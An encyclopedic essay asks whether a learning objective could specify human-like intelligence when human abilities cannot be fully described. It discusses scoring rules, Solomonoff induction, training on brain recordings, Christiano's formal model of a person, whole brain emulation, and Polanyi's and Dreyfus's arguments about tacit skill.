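# Can a Learning Objective Specify Human-Like Intelligence if Human Capacities Cannot Be Fully Described?

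## What it means for an objective to specify a kind of intelligence

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules it should follow. Engineers supply examples and a loss function, which gives the system's output on each example a numerical score, where lower is better. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the system to lower the score. The loss function and the data together make up the learning objective. Some systems learn instead by acting in an environment and collecting a reward, which training makes as large as possible. Their objective is the reward together with the environment. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots are all made with machine learning.

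Researchers in AI, cognitive science and philosophy disagree about whether any learning objective could, even in principle, specify human-like intelligence, meaning cognition that works, generalises and errs as a person's does. People cannot fully describe their own abilities, so they cannot give engineers a complete list of requirements for a machine with the same abilities. It is unclear how much this matters if the machine learns from examples.

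*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the field's founding document, proposed a two-month study by ten people. The study was based on the conjecture that someone could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. On this view, researchers first describe a feature of intelligence and then write a program that simulates it. McCarthy and colleagues thought the major obstacle was a shortage of good programs, more than any shortage of speed or memory. But they also listed "neuron nets", arrangements of artificial neurons that might form concepts, as a topic for the study, and said the problem needed more theoretical work.

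Neural networks have since moved the conjecture's demand for precise description from the intelligence itself to the objective used in training. Engineers who train a network to recognise cats do not first describe what a cat looks like, but they do have to state the objective precisely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, argues that this is difficult because a learning algorithm needs its objective as an explicit mathematical function, while human preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many edge cases unstated. Whether the change is a real gain depends on how much the network can learn from the data.

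### Loss, data and generalisation

Situations in the world and people's responses to them occur with certain probabilities, which together make up a distribution. Ideally, an engineer would minimise the expected loss, which is the average loss over that distribution. But nobody knows the distribution, so engineers instead minimise the average loss over a training set, a finite number of cases drawn from it. *Machine Learning* (2025) and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) both present this substitution, called empirical risk minimisation, as a core principle of the field.

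Engineers train a system on a set of cases in the hope that it will generalise, meaning that it will also do well on new cases. A system with enough capacity can instead store every training case with its answer, which gives it a perfect training score but no useful way to handle a new case. This is an extreme form of overfitting, in which a system fits the accidental features of its sample. Engineers check for overfitting by holding some cases back from training and scoring the system on those. But these cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the system will do in kinds of situations that the source never produces.

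### A person who answers yes 70% of the time

Take one person and one question, say whether she would like a coffee, and suppose that over many occasions she answers yes 70% of the time. Nobody knows why. A system has to predict her answer by giving a probability *q* for yes, and the loss function is the log loss: −ln *q* if she says yes, −ln(1 − *q*) if she says no, where ln is the natural logarithm. A confident prediction that comes true costs almost nothing and a confident one that fails costs a lot. The expected loss is

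0.7 × (−ln *q*) + 0.3 × (−ln(1 − *q*)).

| Prediction *q* | Loss if she says yes | Loss if she says no | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |

Predicting 0.9 is worse on average than predicting 0.5, because three times in ten the loss is 2.30. The expected loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, the only point where its slope, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero. Training that lowers the loss therefore moves the prediction towards her true frequency, even though nobody has described her tastes, her reasons or her brain.

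The same reasoning applies to any probability, not just 0.7. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise the expected score, and they show that the log score has this property. The minimum expected loss, 0.61 in this case, is the entropy of her answers, and no predictor with the same information can do better on average. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) concludes that, for yes-or-no outcomes, minimising a strictly proper loss over the whole population is enough to identify the true probability in each situation.

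Several losses can share one minimum. The Brier score, which squares the gap between prediction and outcome, is also lowest at 0.7, with a floor of 0.21. Other losses that look just as reasonable have their minimum elsewhere. One example is the absolute difference between *q* and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The expected loss is then 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1, so training yields a system that predicts coffee every time. This system guesses her individual answers as well as any could, but it is a poor likeness of her because she answers coffee only 70% of the time.

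The target also depends on what the record includes. Suppose she accepts on 90% of mornings and 50% of evenings, with equally many of each. A system without a clock minimizes its expected loss by predicting 0.7 every time. A system with a clock can predict 0.9 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening, which lowers the expected loss from 0.61 to 0.51. Both systems are right about her given the information they have. A fuller record, with how she slept, when she had her last cup, or even the activity of her whole brain, would shift the target again. The theorem also concerns the full distribution, which a sample only approximates. If six of ten recorded answers are yes, the training loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.6.

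### Description, examples and process

There are at least three ways to specify a thing: describe it, point to examples of it, or give a process that produces it. The Dartmouth conjecture was about description, and the coffee drinker's 70% came from examples.

Description works well for small things. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but a three-rule policy that never loses. In a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann drew on a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised neurons that either fire or do not. If someone can define a behaviour completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, he concluded, some finite network of this kind can carry it out. So a difficulty of principle can arise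 only where a complete description is out of reach. Von Neumann called the converse obvious, that whatever such a network does can be described in this way. If a brain is a finite network, then a complete description of what it does exists in the form of its wiring, whether or not anybody could use it.

When nobody has a definition, examples take its place. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) describe program induction as constructing a program to compute some function, which is typically specified by sample inputs and outputs. A finite set of examples does not determine what to do in a new case, and the loss determines only what counts as a good fit to the examples given.

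Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described an adult mind as the product of its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggested programming a child's mind and then teaching it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. Current networks support a modest version of this idea. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can give an illuminating explanation of how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog. Short equations can specify the architecture, loss function and learning rule, but not the photographs used for training.

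In practice, engineers train a system by describing the loss, pointing to the data and running a training process. The process is not strictly part of the objective, but it matters because many different systems may fit the same data equally well. Which system training produces then depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others.

### What "cannot be fully described" can mean

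The claim that human capacities cannot be fully described conflates several claims, some of which are much stronger objections than others to the idea that a learning objective can specify human-like intelligence.

The mildest version is that people cannot articulate what they do. Turing accepted this. Drivers stop at red and go at green, but a fault might light both lamps at once, and he agreed that no set of rules could cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights. He denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can be conscious of and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. Someone without a complete set of rules of conduct may still obey complete laws of behaviour. Philosophers use the term tacit knowledge for knowledge that a person shows in her actions but cannot put into words.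 This alone is a weak objection to a learning objective, because the coffee drinker cannot explain her 70% rate either, and the loss is still lowest when the prediction matches it.

A stronger claim is that the capacity is incompressible, meaning that no description of it is shorter than the thing itself. Von Neumann began with triangles. One can describe how an organism might class straight-sided triangles together, but the description gets longer and vaguer as one adds triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or marked out only by shading. Triangles are a tiny part of what people see as similar. Von Neumann thought it might be futile to look for a verbal definition of visual analogy in general, since the connections of the visual brain could already be the simplest description of the principle.

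Lillicrap and Kording reach a similar view from machine learning. In 2019, when they wrote, compression methods could not readily get networks for ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters. People also know roughly 30,000 categories of object, with a good deal of information about each. In their example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No short rule generates such facts. This is evidence of what compression had managed by then, but it doesn't prove that no shorter description exists. Even if they are right, something incompressible can still be copied. Copying it takes a great deal of data, and perhaps nobody will understand the copy, but neither problem rules out specifying it by example in principle.

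The claim that there is no fixed set of facts to describe does threaten the objective. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, doubts that a single objective covers all of intelligence and suggests that the ability to make up new objectives may be an important characteristic of human intelligence. On his account, a person's goals depend on her current state, so they change as she learns. *Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that even one individual rarely has a coherent utility function, a consistent scoring of outcomes that an objective could match. If the coffee drinker is still deciding what she likes, and each cup changes her next answer, she may have no "true frequency", in which case the theorem about the minimum would not apply.

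This is also the hardest of the claims to establish. If a person changes in a lawful way, the frequency of each answer may shift over time while the distribution over whole histories of answers stays fixed. Gershman himself gives a formula for how an agent might choose its goals, favouring those on which it can expect to do better than it had predicted. Goals can therefore change according to a fixed rule, and someone who denies that objectives can capture people also has to argue that no such rule exists.

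### Behaviour, inner workings and capacity

The respect in which the machine is supposed to resemble a person also matters. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry them out. A machine could resemble people at any one of these levels but not at the others. For instance, it could reach human-like judgements through internal representations entirely unlike those of people.

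Behaviour is the easiest target to write an objective for, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) describes ordinary training as targeting it. Brain activity produces text and similar products, which AI developers collect, and other outputs such as eye movements, which they mostly ignore. Training aims to match the distribution of the collected outputs, without considering the brain activity that produced them. Mineault and colleagues want training to take that activity into account, because they expect a model that shares the underlying processes to generalise more as people do and to fail in ways that people can anticipate. An objective that targets those processes needs either measurements of them or a reliable way to infer them from behaviour.

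A person's capacity is what they could do across all situations, including those that never arise, whereas a record of behaviour contains only what happened. Turing set up a short programme on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The programme's capacity was definite, but people could not discover it by observing the programme's behaviour, however long they watched.

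None of these targets is the same as human-level performance, which means doing tasks as well as people do, by any method. Ying and colleagues use "human-like" only for qualitative similarity, such as similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers across a population. To see how much the two differ, they gave 117 people items from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social support. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On the social support items they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A machine with a perfect score on those benchmarks would be above human level and would therefore not answer as people do.

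Models can keep failing differently from people even as their performance improves. Mineault and colleagues compared the length of software task that models and people complete 80% of the time with the length they complete half the time. The 80% length is about a fifth of the 50% length for leading models and about a twenty-fifth for people, so people's success rate falls much more gradually as tasks get longer. The ratio for models has barely changed since GPT-4, while the length of task that the best model in the comparison completes half the time has risen from four minutes to sixteen hours.

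Many engineers do not mind if a machine's intelligence is unlike a human's. Lake and colleagues cite a textbook remark by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. That is a good reason to stop studying birds if the aim is to fly, but it does not help someone who wants to build human-like intelligence, which is more like trying to build a bird.

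### The positions

One position is that nobody needs to describe human intelligence, because a complete recording of a brain's activity, inputs and outputs would serve as training data. Some philosophers object that words and rules cannot fully capture human skill. Other critics argue that human behaviour has no fixed distribution from which to draw examples, since people and their circumstances keep changing, partly through people's own actions. Others, following Turing's idea of a child programme, would specify how humans learn and leave open what the learner becomes.

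## The case that a complete recording of brain activity would be enough

Suppose instruments could record everything a person's brain does over a long period, along with every signal it receives from her senses and body and every signal it sends out. The argument that such a recording would specify her intelligence has four premises.

1. The brain produces the person's capacities.
2. The brain's workings are physical, and a computer could in principle calculate them closely enough to act as she does.
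3. A complete recording samples those workings.
4. A loss that rewards predicting the recording is lowest for a model that behaves as the brain does.

If all four hold, an engineer can specify a person's intelligence without describing it, by supplying the recording and the loss. A pianist may not know how she shapes a phrase, but the recording contains the signals to her fingers, and a model that predicts those signals well enough has learned whatever she does to shape it.

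Critics who locate skill partly in the body and its surroundings reject premise 1, that the brain produces human capacities. A defender can accept the milder claim that the body affects how the brain thinks. In *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the blogger erabinov asks what a mathematical model of a brain would have to include, and reports being less charitable and less analytical when hungry, and thinking best on a walk or face down on a couch. Hunger reaches the brain through nerves and blood chemistry, so the defender can count it among the recorded inputs. But a model without a real or simulated body will not get those inputs, so it may not act as the recorded person would.

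Philosophers who hold that skilled action follows no rules usually attack premise 2, that a computer could calculate the brain's workings closely enough. How accurate the calculation must be depends on how the brain carries information. Von Neumann considered a nerve that signals pressure by how often it fires all-or-none pulses, perhaps 125 a second under high pressure and 71 under low. This method is inefficient, since it takes a million pulses to express a number that needs only about twenty binary digits. But a missed pulse hardly changes the message, whereas one wrong binary digit can ruin it. If most of the brain works like this, a simulation with small errors could still act as the person does. It is far from certain that most of the brain does, because a pressure nerve is about as simple as any part of the nervous system.

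The objection that human behaviour has no fixed distribution applies to premise 3, because a sample has to come from some distribution. Premise 4 contains two claims. The first is that a model with the right probabilities has the lowest expected loss, which mathematicians have proved. The second is that a model with the right probabilities for the recorded situations would also act like her in other situations, which they have not proved. People who argue that a record of activity is compatible with more than one mechanism dispute the second claim.

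Some sceptics can accept all four premises. One might hold that the objective picks out the right model but no learner could find it in a feasible amount of time. Another might hold that even a perfect copy of what a person does would not determine which of her answers are mistakes.

### What the mathematics guarantees

For the coffee drinker, the log loss was lowest when the prediction matched her true frequency of 70%. The same holds for a recording split into a long series of yes-or-no readings, such as whether a given neuron fired in a given millisecond, if a model is scored on the probability it gives each reading based on all the earlier ones. The expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones after every history that can occur. Its predictions after histories that never occur don't affect the expected loss. For example, if nobody ever offers the coffee drinker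 tea, two models that differ only in whether they predict she would accept it have the same expected loss.

This result concerns an average over the whole distribution, whereas a recording is one finite string. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, published a method for predicting how a single string continues. Solomonoff induction considers every program that a general-purpose computer could run and gives a program of *l* bits a weight of 2^(−*l*), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards programs whose output contradicts the string so far. The predicted probability that the next reading is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that output a 1 next.

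Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives the bound that Solomonoff proved for this method in 1978:

Σₖ E[(ξₖ − μₖ)²] < (ln 2 / 2) × *K*

Here μₖ is the true probability that reading *k* is a 1, given the earlier readings, and ξₖ is Solomonoff's prediction of it. E is the average over the strings the source might produce, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The bound holds up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer.

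Solomonoff's mixture of programs gives a program for the true source a weight of about 2^(−*K*), so it gives any string at least 2^(−*K*) times the probability that the true source gives it. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the true source's by at most *K* ln 2, no matter how long the string is. For any yes-or-no reading, the expected extra log loss is at least twice the squared error in the probability. (Predicting 0.9 for the coffee drinker instead of the true 0.7 adds 0.15 to the expected log loss, and twice the squared error is 0.08.) The total squared error is therefore at most half of *K* ln 2.

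Suppose, purely for illustration, that *K* is 10¹⁵ bits. The total squared error over all time is then below 3.5 × 10¹⁴. A hundred billion neurons read a thousand times a second yield 10¹⁴ readings every second, so after ten hours the average squared error per reading is below 0.0001, which corresponds to probabilities that are off by about one percentage point.

The average makes the predictor look better than it is, though. A neuron that fires a few times a second is silent in nearly all of its thousand readings, and silence is easy to predict. A predictor could get the silent readings right and still make large errors on the rare readings that decide whether she says yes or no. Solomonoff's bound ensures that such errors eventually shrink toward zero, but not that the important ones do so early.

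The bound also rests on strong assumptions. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* (Hutter, 2001) states that the source can be any probabilistic process that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could compute. This condition restates premise 2, so the bound cannot support that premise. The source here also includes the world that supplies the coffee drinker's inputs, so *K* covers the complexity of her surroundings as well as that of her brain. However, the source can change over time. Her tastes can change with every cup, and the bound still holds as long as some program computes the change.

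The last assumption is unlimited computation, and even that understates what the scheme requires. Hutter describes Solomonoff's scheme as uncomputable, which means that no computer could run it exactly, however fast. This is because there is no general way to work out which of the infinitely many programs will ever produce the output in question. So the bound establishes that a long enough recording contains the information needed to predict how it continues, but it does not provide a way to extract that information.

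### Why pointing may work where describing fails

If the brain has no description shorter than itself, *K* is very large and the predictor needs a longer recording, but the bound still holds and the total error is finite. Von Neumann suggested that the wiring of the visual brain may be the simplest definition of what people see as similar. His suggestion therefore helps the case for a recording.

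Von Neumann's suggestion was part of a more general one. Any behaviour that we can describe completely corresponds to some finite network, so we can state it either as a set of principles or as a network. The principles are shorter in simple cases, but he thought the network might be shorter in very complicated ones, and that a real object might be "the simplest description of itself". He expected that logic would have to become more like neurology, rather than the reverse.

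If he was right, an engineer would do better to use the brain itself as the specification than to write a description of it, because this requires only access to the brain. The engineer would then have to measure the brain, but being unable to summarise the measurements would not make them harder to take.

Von Neumann was equally firm that any single phase of behaviour can be described in words, however long the description, and he called denying this a form of "logical mysticism". He doubted that the whole of behaviour could be described at once, so his argument does not support a critic who claims that words could never capture one particular skill, such as riding a bicycle.

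However, his suggestion is about the brain's wiring, so it supports scanning a brain more directly than recording its activity, unless the activity also reveals the wiring. Whether it does is a separate, disputed question.

### Training networks to match brain activity

In *WBE and DRL* (2018), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed using brain recordings in ordinary machine learning. Gwern credited the Reddit user starspawn0 with drawing attention to the idea, and presented it as a middle way between training networks from scratch and copying a brain neuron by neuron.

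In Gwern's proposal, researchers would show a set of images to a group of people and record their brain activity. They would then run a "seed" network on the same images, measure how far its internal activity is from one person's recordings, and adjust its weights slightly to reduce the mismatch. They would repeat this many times, switching to another person's recordings each time. Gwern modelled the procedure on MAML, a method that searches for starting weights from which a network can quickly learn any of a family of related tasks. In the proposal, people take the place of the tasks. The aim is to capture the general algorithm that each brain carries out in a slightly different way, rather than to copy any one person. Gwern hoped that the resulting network would generalise more like people do and need fewer examples to learn something new.

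Engineers could also use recordings in other parts of the objective. They could use the difference between a person's brain responses to two images to measure how different the images are in meaning. They could search for network designs whose activity has the same statistics as the brain's, or use brain responses as the reward where labels are hard to get, as with moral judgements or feelings of safety. In one of Gwern's examples, eye movements, a recording supplies what a description cannot, because people cannot explain their eye movements but an eye tracker can easily record them.

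Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, discussed the idea in December 2025 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He thought he had first met it in Gwern's post. An image classifier normally learns from a label such as "cat" or "dog", which carries very little information. Marblestone described adding a second target, a long list of measurements of what a person's brain does when she sees the same picture. The network has to predict both, so the loss has two parts:

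total loss = label loss + λ × brain-prediction loss,

where λ sets how much the brain data count. He thinks of the extra term as a way of nudging the network to represent cats and dogs as people do, which might make it harder to fool with adversarial examples, images that someone has altered slightly in order to mislead a network.

Marblestone distinguished this from distillation, in which engineers train one network to copy another. He said that nobody has a good proposal for distilling a brain, and that doing so would require a much richer interface to the brain than exists. The closest work he mentioned is by Andreas Tolias and others, on networks that stand in for a piece of visual cortex. He attributed the lack of data to the order in which technologies happened to arrive. If every phone were also a brain scanner, he said, engineers would already be training AI on brain signals.

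The combined loss is a much weaker objective than the one in the four-premise argument. For example, most people might mistake a picture of a cat for a dog. A large enough network can label the picture correctly and separately predict the brain activity of people who get it wrong, so it can score well on both parts of the loss without making the human mistake. The hope is that the network will use some of the same internal machinery for both predictions, and that this will make its labelling more human. But the loss does not require this sharing, and whether it happens depends on the network's inductive bias.

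In the Reddit discussion of the proposal, one commenter objected that such models reproduce brain activity too coarsely and unreliably to capture the logic of how the brain works, and said they would bet against better imaging changing that. Gwern replied that the approach had received orders of magnitude less effort than standard methods, and compared its state to that of deep learning in 2008. Gwern later added that some of the striking early results from EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp, came from flawed experiments that leaked information about the test cases into training. The commenter's objection is serious for anyone working with present instruments, but it doesn't apply to a complete recording, which is by definition not coarse.

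It is less clear that a complete recording of brain activity avoids a problem raised by Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, in a conversation with the podcaster Daniel Filan about how to reproduce human values in machines. Pope compared two ways of copying a painting. A photograph matches the original's colours better than any painter could. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint mattered, a second painter's version would keep at least some of it, while the photograph would keep none. Pope agreed that the photograph is better if one knows everything one wants to copy, but he worried about the features that nobody thought to measure.

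Even for a "complete" recording, somebody has to choose which physical quantities to measure, and the choice depends on a theory of what matters in a brain. Marblestone gave Patel an example. The cerebellum can learn that a puff of air will hit the eye a certain number of milliseconds after a flash, so that the eyelid closes in time. Some cells there appear to store the length of the delay in the cell body, rather than in the connections between cells. Marblestone still thinks that connections account for most learning, but an instrument that tracked only connections would miss what those cells had learned. A recording of all firing would show the effect of that learning, but only if the flash and the puff occurred during the recording.

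### Christiano's simplest model of a person

The most exact attempt to specify a person using data about them comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who was trying to define a precise goal for a powerful AI at a time when nobody could write down what humans value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for the strategy of specifying a process that would work out the right values instead of listing them. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned this strategy into a mathematical definition.

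The definition starts from detailed data about a real person, including brain imaging. It then defines the person as a mathematical object *H*, the simplest model that fits the data. Christiano later described *H* in *What is paul-boxing?* as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". "Simplest" means roughly the shortest program, so *H* is the program to which Solomonoff induction would give the most weight. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the rest of the definition. The virtual human gets a great deal of computing power and can copy himself, and the AI's goal is whatever he would finally report his values to be.

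Nobody has to run any of this. Erabinov compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which specifies *n* exactly even though *n* would be very hard to calculate. The AI would reason about what *H* would conclude, as a mathematician can reason about *n*.

In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano wanted such a definition because he thought that people facing a threat of catastrophe should work on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to people with more time. He did not think that anyone should run an AI with this goal. But the definition was precise enough for critics to object to particular parts of it, and to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

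Whether an objective can specify human-like intelligence depends more on how *H* is defined than on what *H* is for. Christiano himself had already argued, in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), that under definitions of this kind the shortest program that fits the data may not be a model of the person. If the universe follows deterministic laws that can be stated briefly, the shortest way to reproduce her behaviour may be to write down those laws and then specify where in the universe she is. This program gets every recorded answer right, but it describes a whole universe, and it is not obvious how to extract her from it and give her access to an unlimited computer. A worse possibility is that the data come from a simulation run by someone with far greater resources, who could then control what the data show. Both hazards count against premise 4, because the model with the best score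 may not behave as the brain does outside the circumstances of the recording.

Another objection is that minds are fragile, so a small error in the model of a person might leave something that doesn't think at all, much as flipping random bits in a computer rarely does anything useful. Christiano replies in *What is paul-boxing?* that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because if slightly wrong models behave very differently from her, a few observations are enough to rule them out. This reply works for errors that affect what she does in recorded situations, but not for errors that would show only in situations nobody recorded.

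Christiano's construction puts *H* in exactly those other situations. In the comments on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a reader imagined someone kidnapping a person and shutting him in a box for the rest of his life to answer a moral question. After ten years he might be mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would first build himself a pleasant place to work and some company, but agreed that the person's values might change in other ways. Someone who finds an infinitely powerful computer on his desk will soon realise that he is in a hypothetical situation, and might then start to care more about hypothetical people. No recording of an ordinary life contains anything like this, so the construction depends on *H* matching the person's behaviour far outside the data.

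A different commenter argued that a definition can specify a person without telling an AI anything about her. The commenter proposed replacing the brain-imaging data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that in practice only those data would produce, and adding an instruction to find the original data by trying every possibility. The new definition would specify the same person, but an AI that cannot break the code could learn nothing about her from it, not even that she would object to torture. Christiano thought the AI could use the models that humans already have of one another, or simply ask. The commenter answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human to do so.

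The hash is consistent with the claim that data can specify a person. If anything, it makes the claim look trivial, since a string of gibberish specifies her just as well. Engineers also want a learning objective to provide a score that shows whether the learner is getting closer. Matching the raw recording provides one, because a half-right model predicts the recording better than a poor one does, whereas every model but the right one fails equally to match the hash.

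*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalised handing the work over to simulated humans but left the work itself undone. It favours discovering the human decision procedure through cognitive neuroscience and then idealising it, which again requires a description. Erabinov adds that the definition leaves open whose brain to use, at what age, in what environment and for how long. An engineer with a complete recording also has to choose whose brain to record and at what age. One person's recording specifies only that person, and getting from there to human-like intelligence in general takes a further decision, such as Gwern's averaging over many brains.

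Christiano later said that other proposals had mostly superseded the idea of defining a person by the simplest model, and that the idea had never really been necessary to his plan.

### Whole brain emulation

If both the recording and the model become as detailed as possible, the result is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. The model has a simulated neuron for each real one and copies the connections from a scan. One can think of this as training on a learning objective with almost nothing left to learn, since training only has to set the remaining parameters so that the simulated activity matches the recorded activity.

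A model trained only on a record of the coffee drinker's behaviour has no data on what she would do with tea. An emulation built from the scan copies the brain structure that produces her behaviour. If the copy is accurate, it will respond to tea as she would, for the same reasons, even if no one ever offered her any. It would also make the same mistakes. Premise 4 is easiest to defend in this version of the argument, because the model's behaviour in new situations comes from that structure and not from a guess about how the data continue. The premises that the brain produces her capacities and that a computer could calculate its workings are as open to dispute as before, and the second must now hold for every neuron.

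Gwern considers brain emulation in some ways the worst and least efficient route to general AI, and thinks it plausible that a network trained to imitate brains would reach general AI long before anyone had scanned and simulated a whole brain. These are good reasons for a company not to attempt emulation, but they have no bearing on whether an emulation would specify a person.

Even a perfect map of the brain would not be an emulation. Marblestone explained to Patel that the best maps now in development show the connections between neurons and the molecules at each connection, but not how strong the connections are or what effect they have when the brain is running. Researchers would also have to record brain activity and learn how it relates to the map. The maps are also expensive. The research group E11 Bio and others hope to cut the cost of mapping a mouse brain from several billion dollars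 to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so mapping one at that rate would still cost billions.

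## The case that human skill cannot be put into words or rules

The argument for a complete recording treats a skill as something that goes on in a brain whether or not anybody can state it. An older argument starts from the fact that nobody can state it and concludes that no machine could have it. Turing called this the "argument from informality of behaviour". He doubted that anyone put it quite so baldly, but he took it to run roughly as follows:

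1. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct to live by, people would be no better than machines.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So people are not machines.

Turing accepted the second premise, that people follow no complete set of rules of conduct, citing the faulty traffic light. But the conclusion does not follow. The same reasoning would show that cats are not mammals, because all dogs are mammals and cats are not dogs. The argument becomes valid if one replaces rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", because Turing held that every machine obeys such laws. The second premise then becomes that people obey no complete set of laws of behaviour, and the traffic light is no evidence for that. Scientists could find such laws only by observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which they could say they had searched enough to conclude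 that none exist.

Given this reply, anyone who concludes that machines cannot have a skill because people cannot put it into words needs a further argument. The reply does not show that the laws exist, however.

### Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, opened the argument of *The Tacit Dimension* with the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already explained why in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), a paper for physicists. A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small muscular acts. She must in some sense know how to perform them, yet she may have no idea what they are. Polanyi's explanation was that she relies on these acts while attending to the ride, and she cannot rely on them and attend to them at the same time. Similarly, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball fails to make the stroke,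 and someone who says "table" twenty times while attending to her lips and tongue finds that the word stops meaning anything.

Polanyi thought that perception and judgement, like skill, cannot be fully put into words. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness of a suspect. The likeness was only one clue among others, and a witness who fails to recognise a man from a photograph may still pick him out at an identity parade. Medical students can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless until they have practised applying it at the bedside.

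Someone else may still find out what the skilled person does. Polanyi accepted that motion studies might show how cyclists balance, although he thought such studies were always incomplete. His point was that cyclists knew how to balance before anyone had studied them. He also cited an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. They could not have told anyone about the twitch, but the experimenters observed it by amplifying the muscle's electrical signals a million times, and a complete recording would also contain it.

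Polanyi's argument is therefore a good reason not to build a machine by interviewing experts, but a much weaker reason not to train one on what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared experts' own accounts of their tacit knowledge with accounts that language models drew from the experts' conversations. With very few examples, the models' accounts did not lead to good answers, but with enough examples they led to better answers than the experts' accounts did. The study measured the quality of the answers, so it does not show that a model reaches them the way an expert would.

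Polanyi's remarks on teaching are harder to set aside. He argued that people can teach a skill without being able to put it fully into words, because a teacher always depends on the pupil's intelligent effort. Even defining a word for an external object ultimately requires pointing at instances of it, and the pupil has to work out the meaning from them. A pupil who succeeds has "discovered for himself something we have not been able to tell him". A network that learns from examples must likewise rely on its inductive bias to supply whatever they omit. Polanyi's account does not imply that a network must fail at this. But human pupils probably reach similar conclusions from the same examples because they have similar brains and upbringings, and a network has neither unless somebody arranges it.

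*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that discrete if-then rules cannot capture variables that continuously affect one another, however many rules one writes. That may be true of if-then rules, but it cannot be true of digital computers in general, since a trained network running on one is a long series of discrete steps. Turing answered a similar objection by comparing a digital computer with a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities. The computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer when asked for the value of π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. In the coffee drinker example, the log loss is likewise lowest when a model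 gives the right probabilities, even if it cannot predict each choice.

### Dreyfus on the background of practices

In 1973 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed giving computers common sense using "frames", data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party. Each frame has slots for the relevant facts and default values to fill them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a system of frames is not in a situation. To use the birthday frame, the program must first recognise that the situation is a birthday party. If that takes another frame, the program needs a further frame to select that one, and so on without end.

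University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a set of course notes, gives a simpler version of the regress, which it credits to Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule for recognising plants mentions leaves, bark, green and oval, and each of these needs its own rule. If this ends with things people recognise without a rule, there was no reason to assume a rule for plants.

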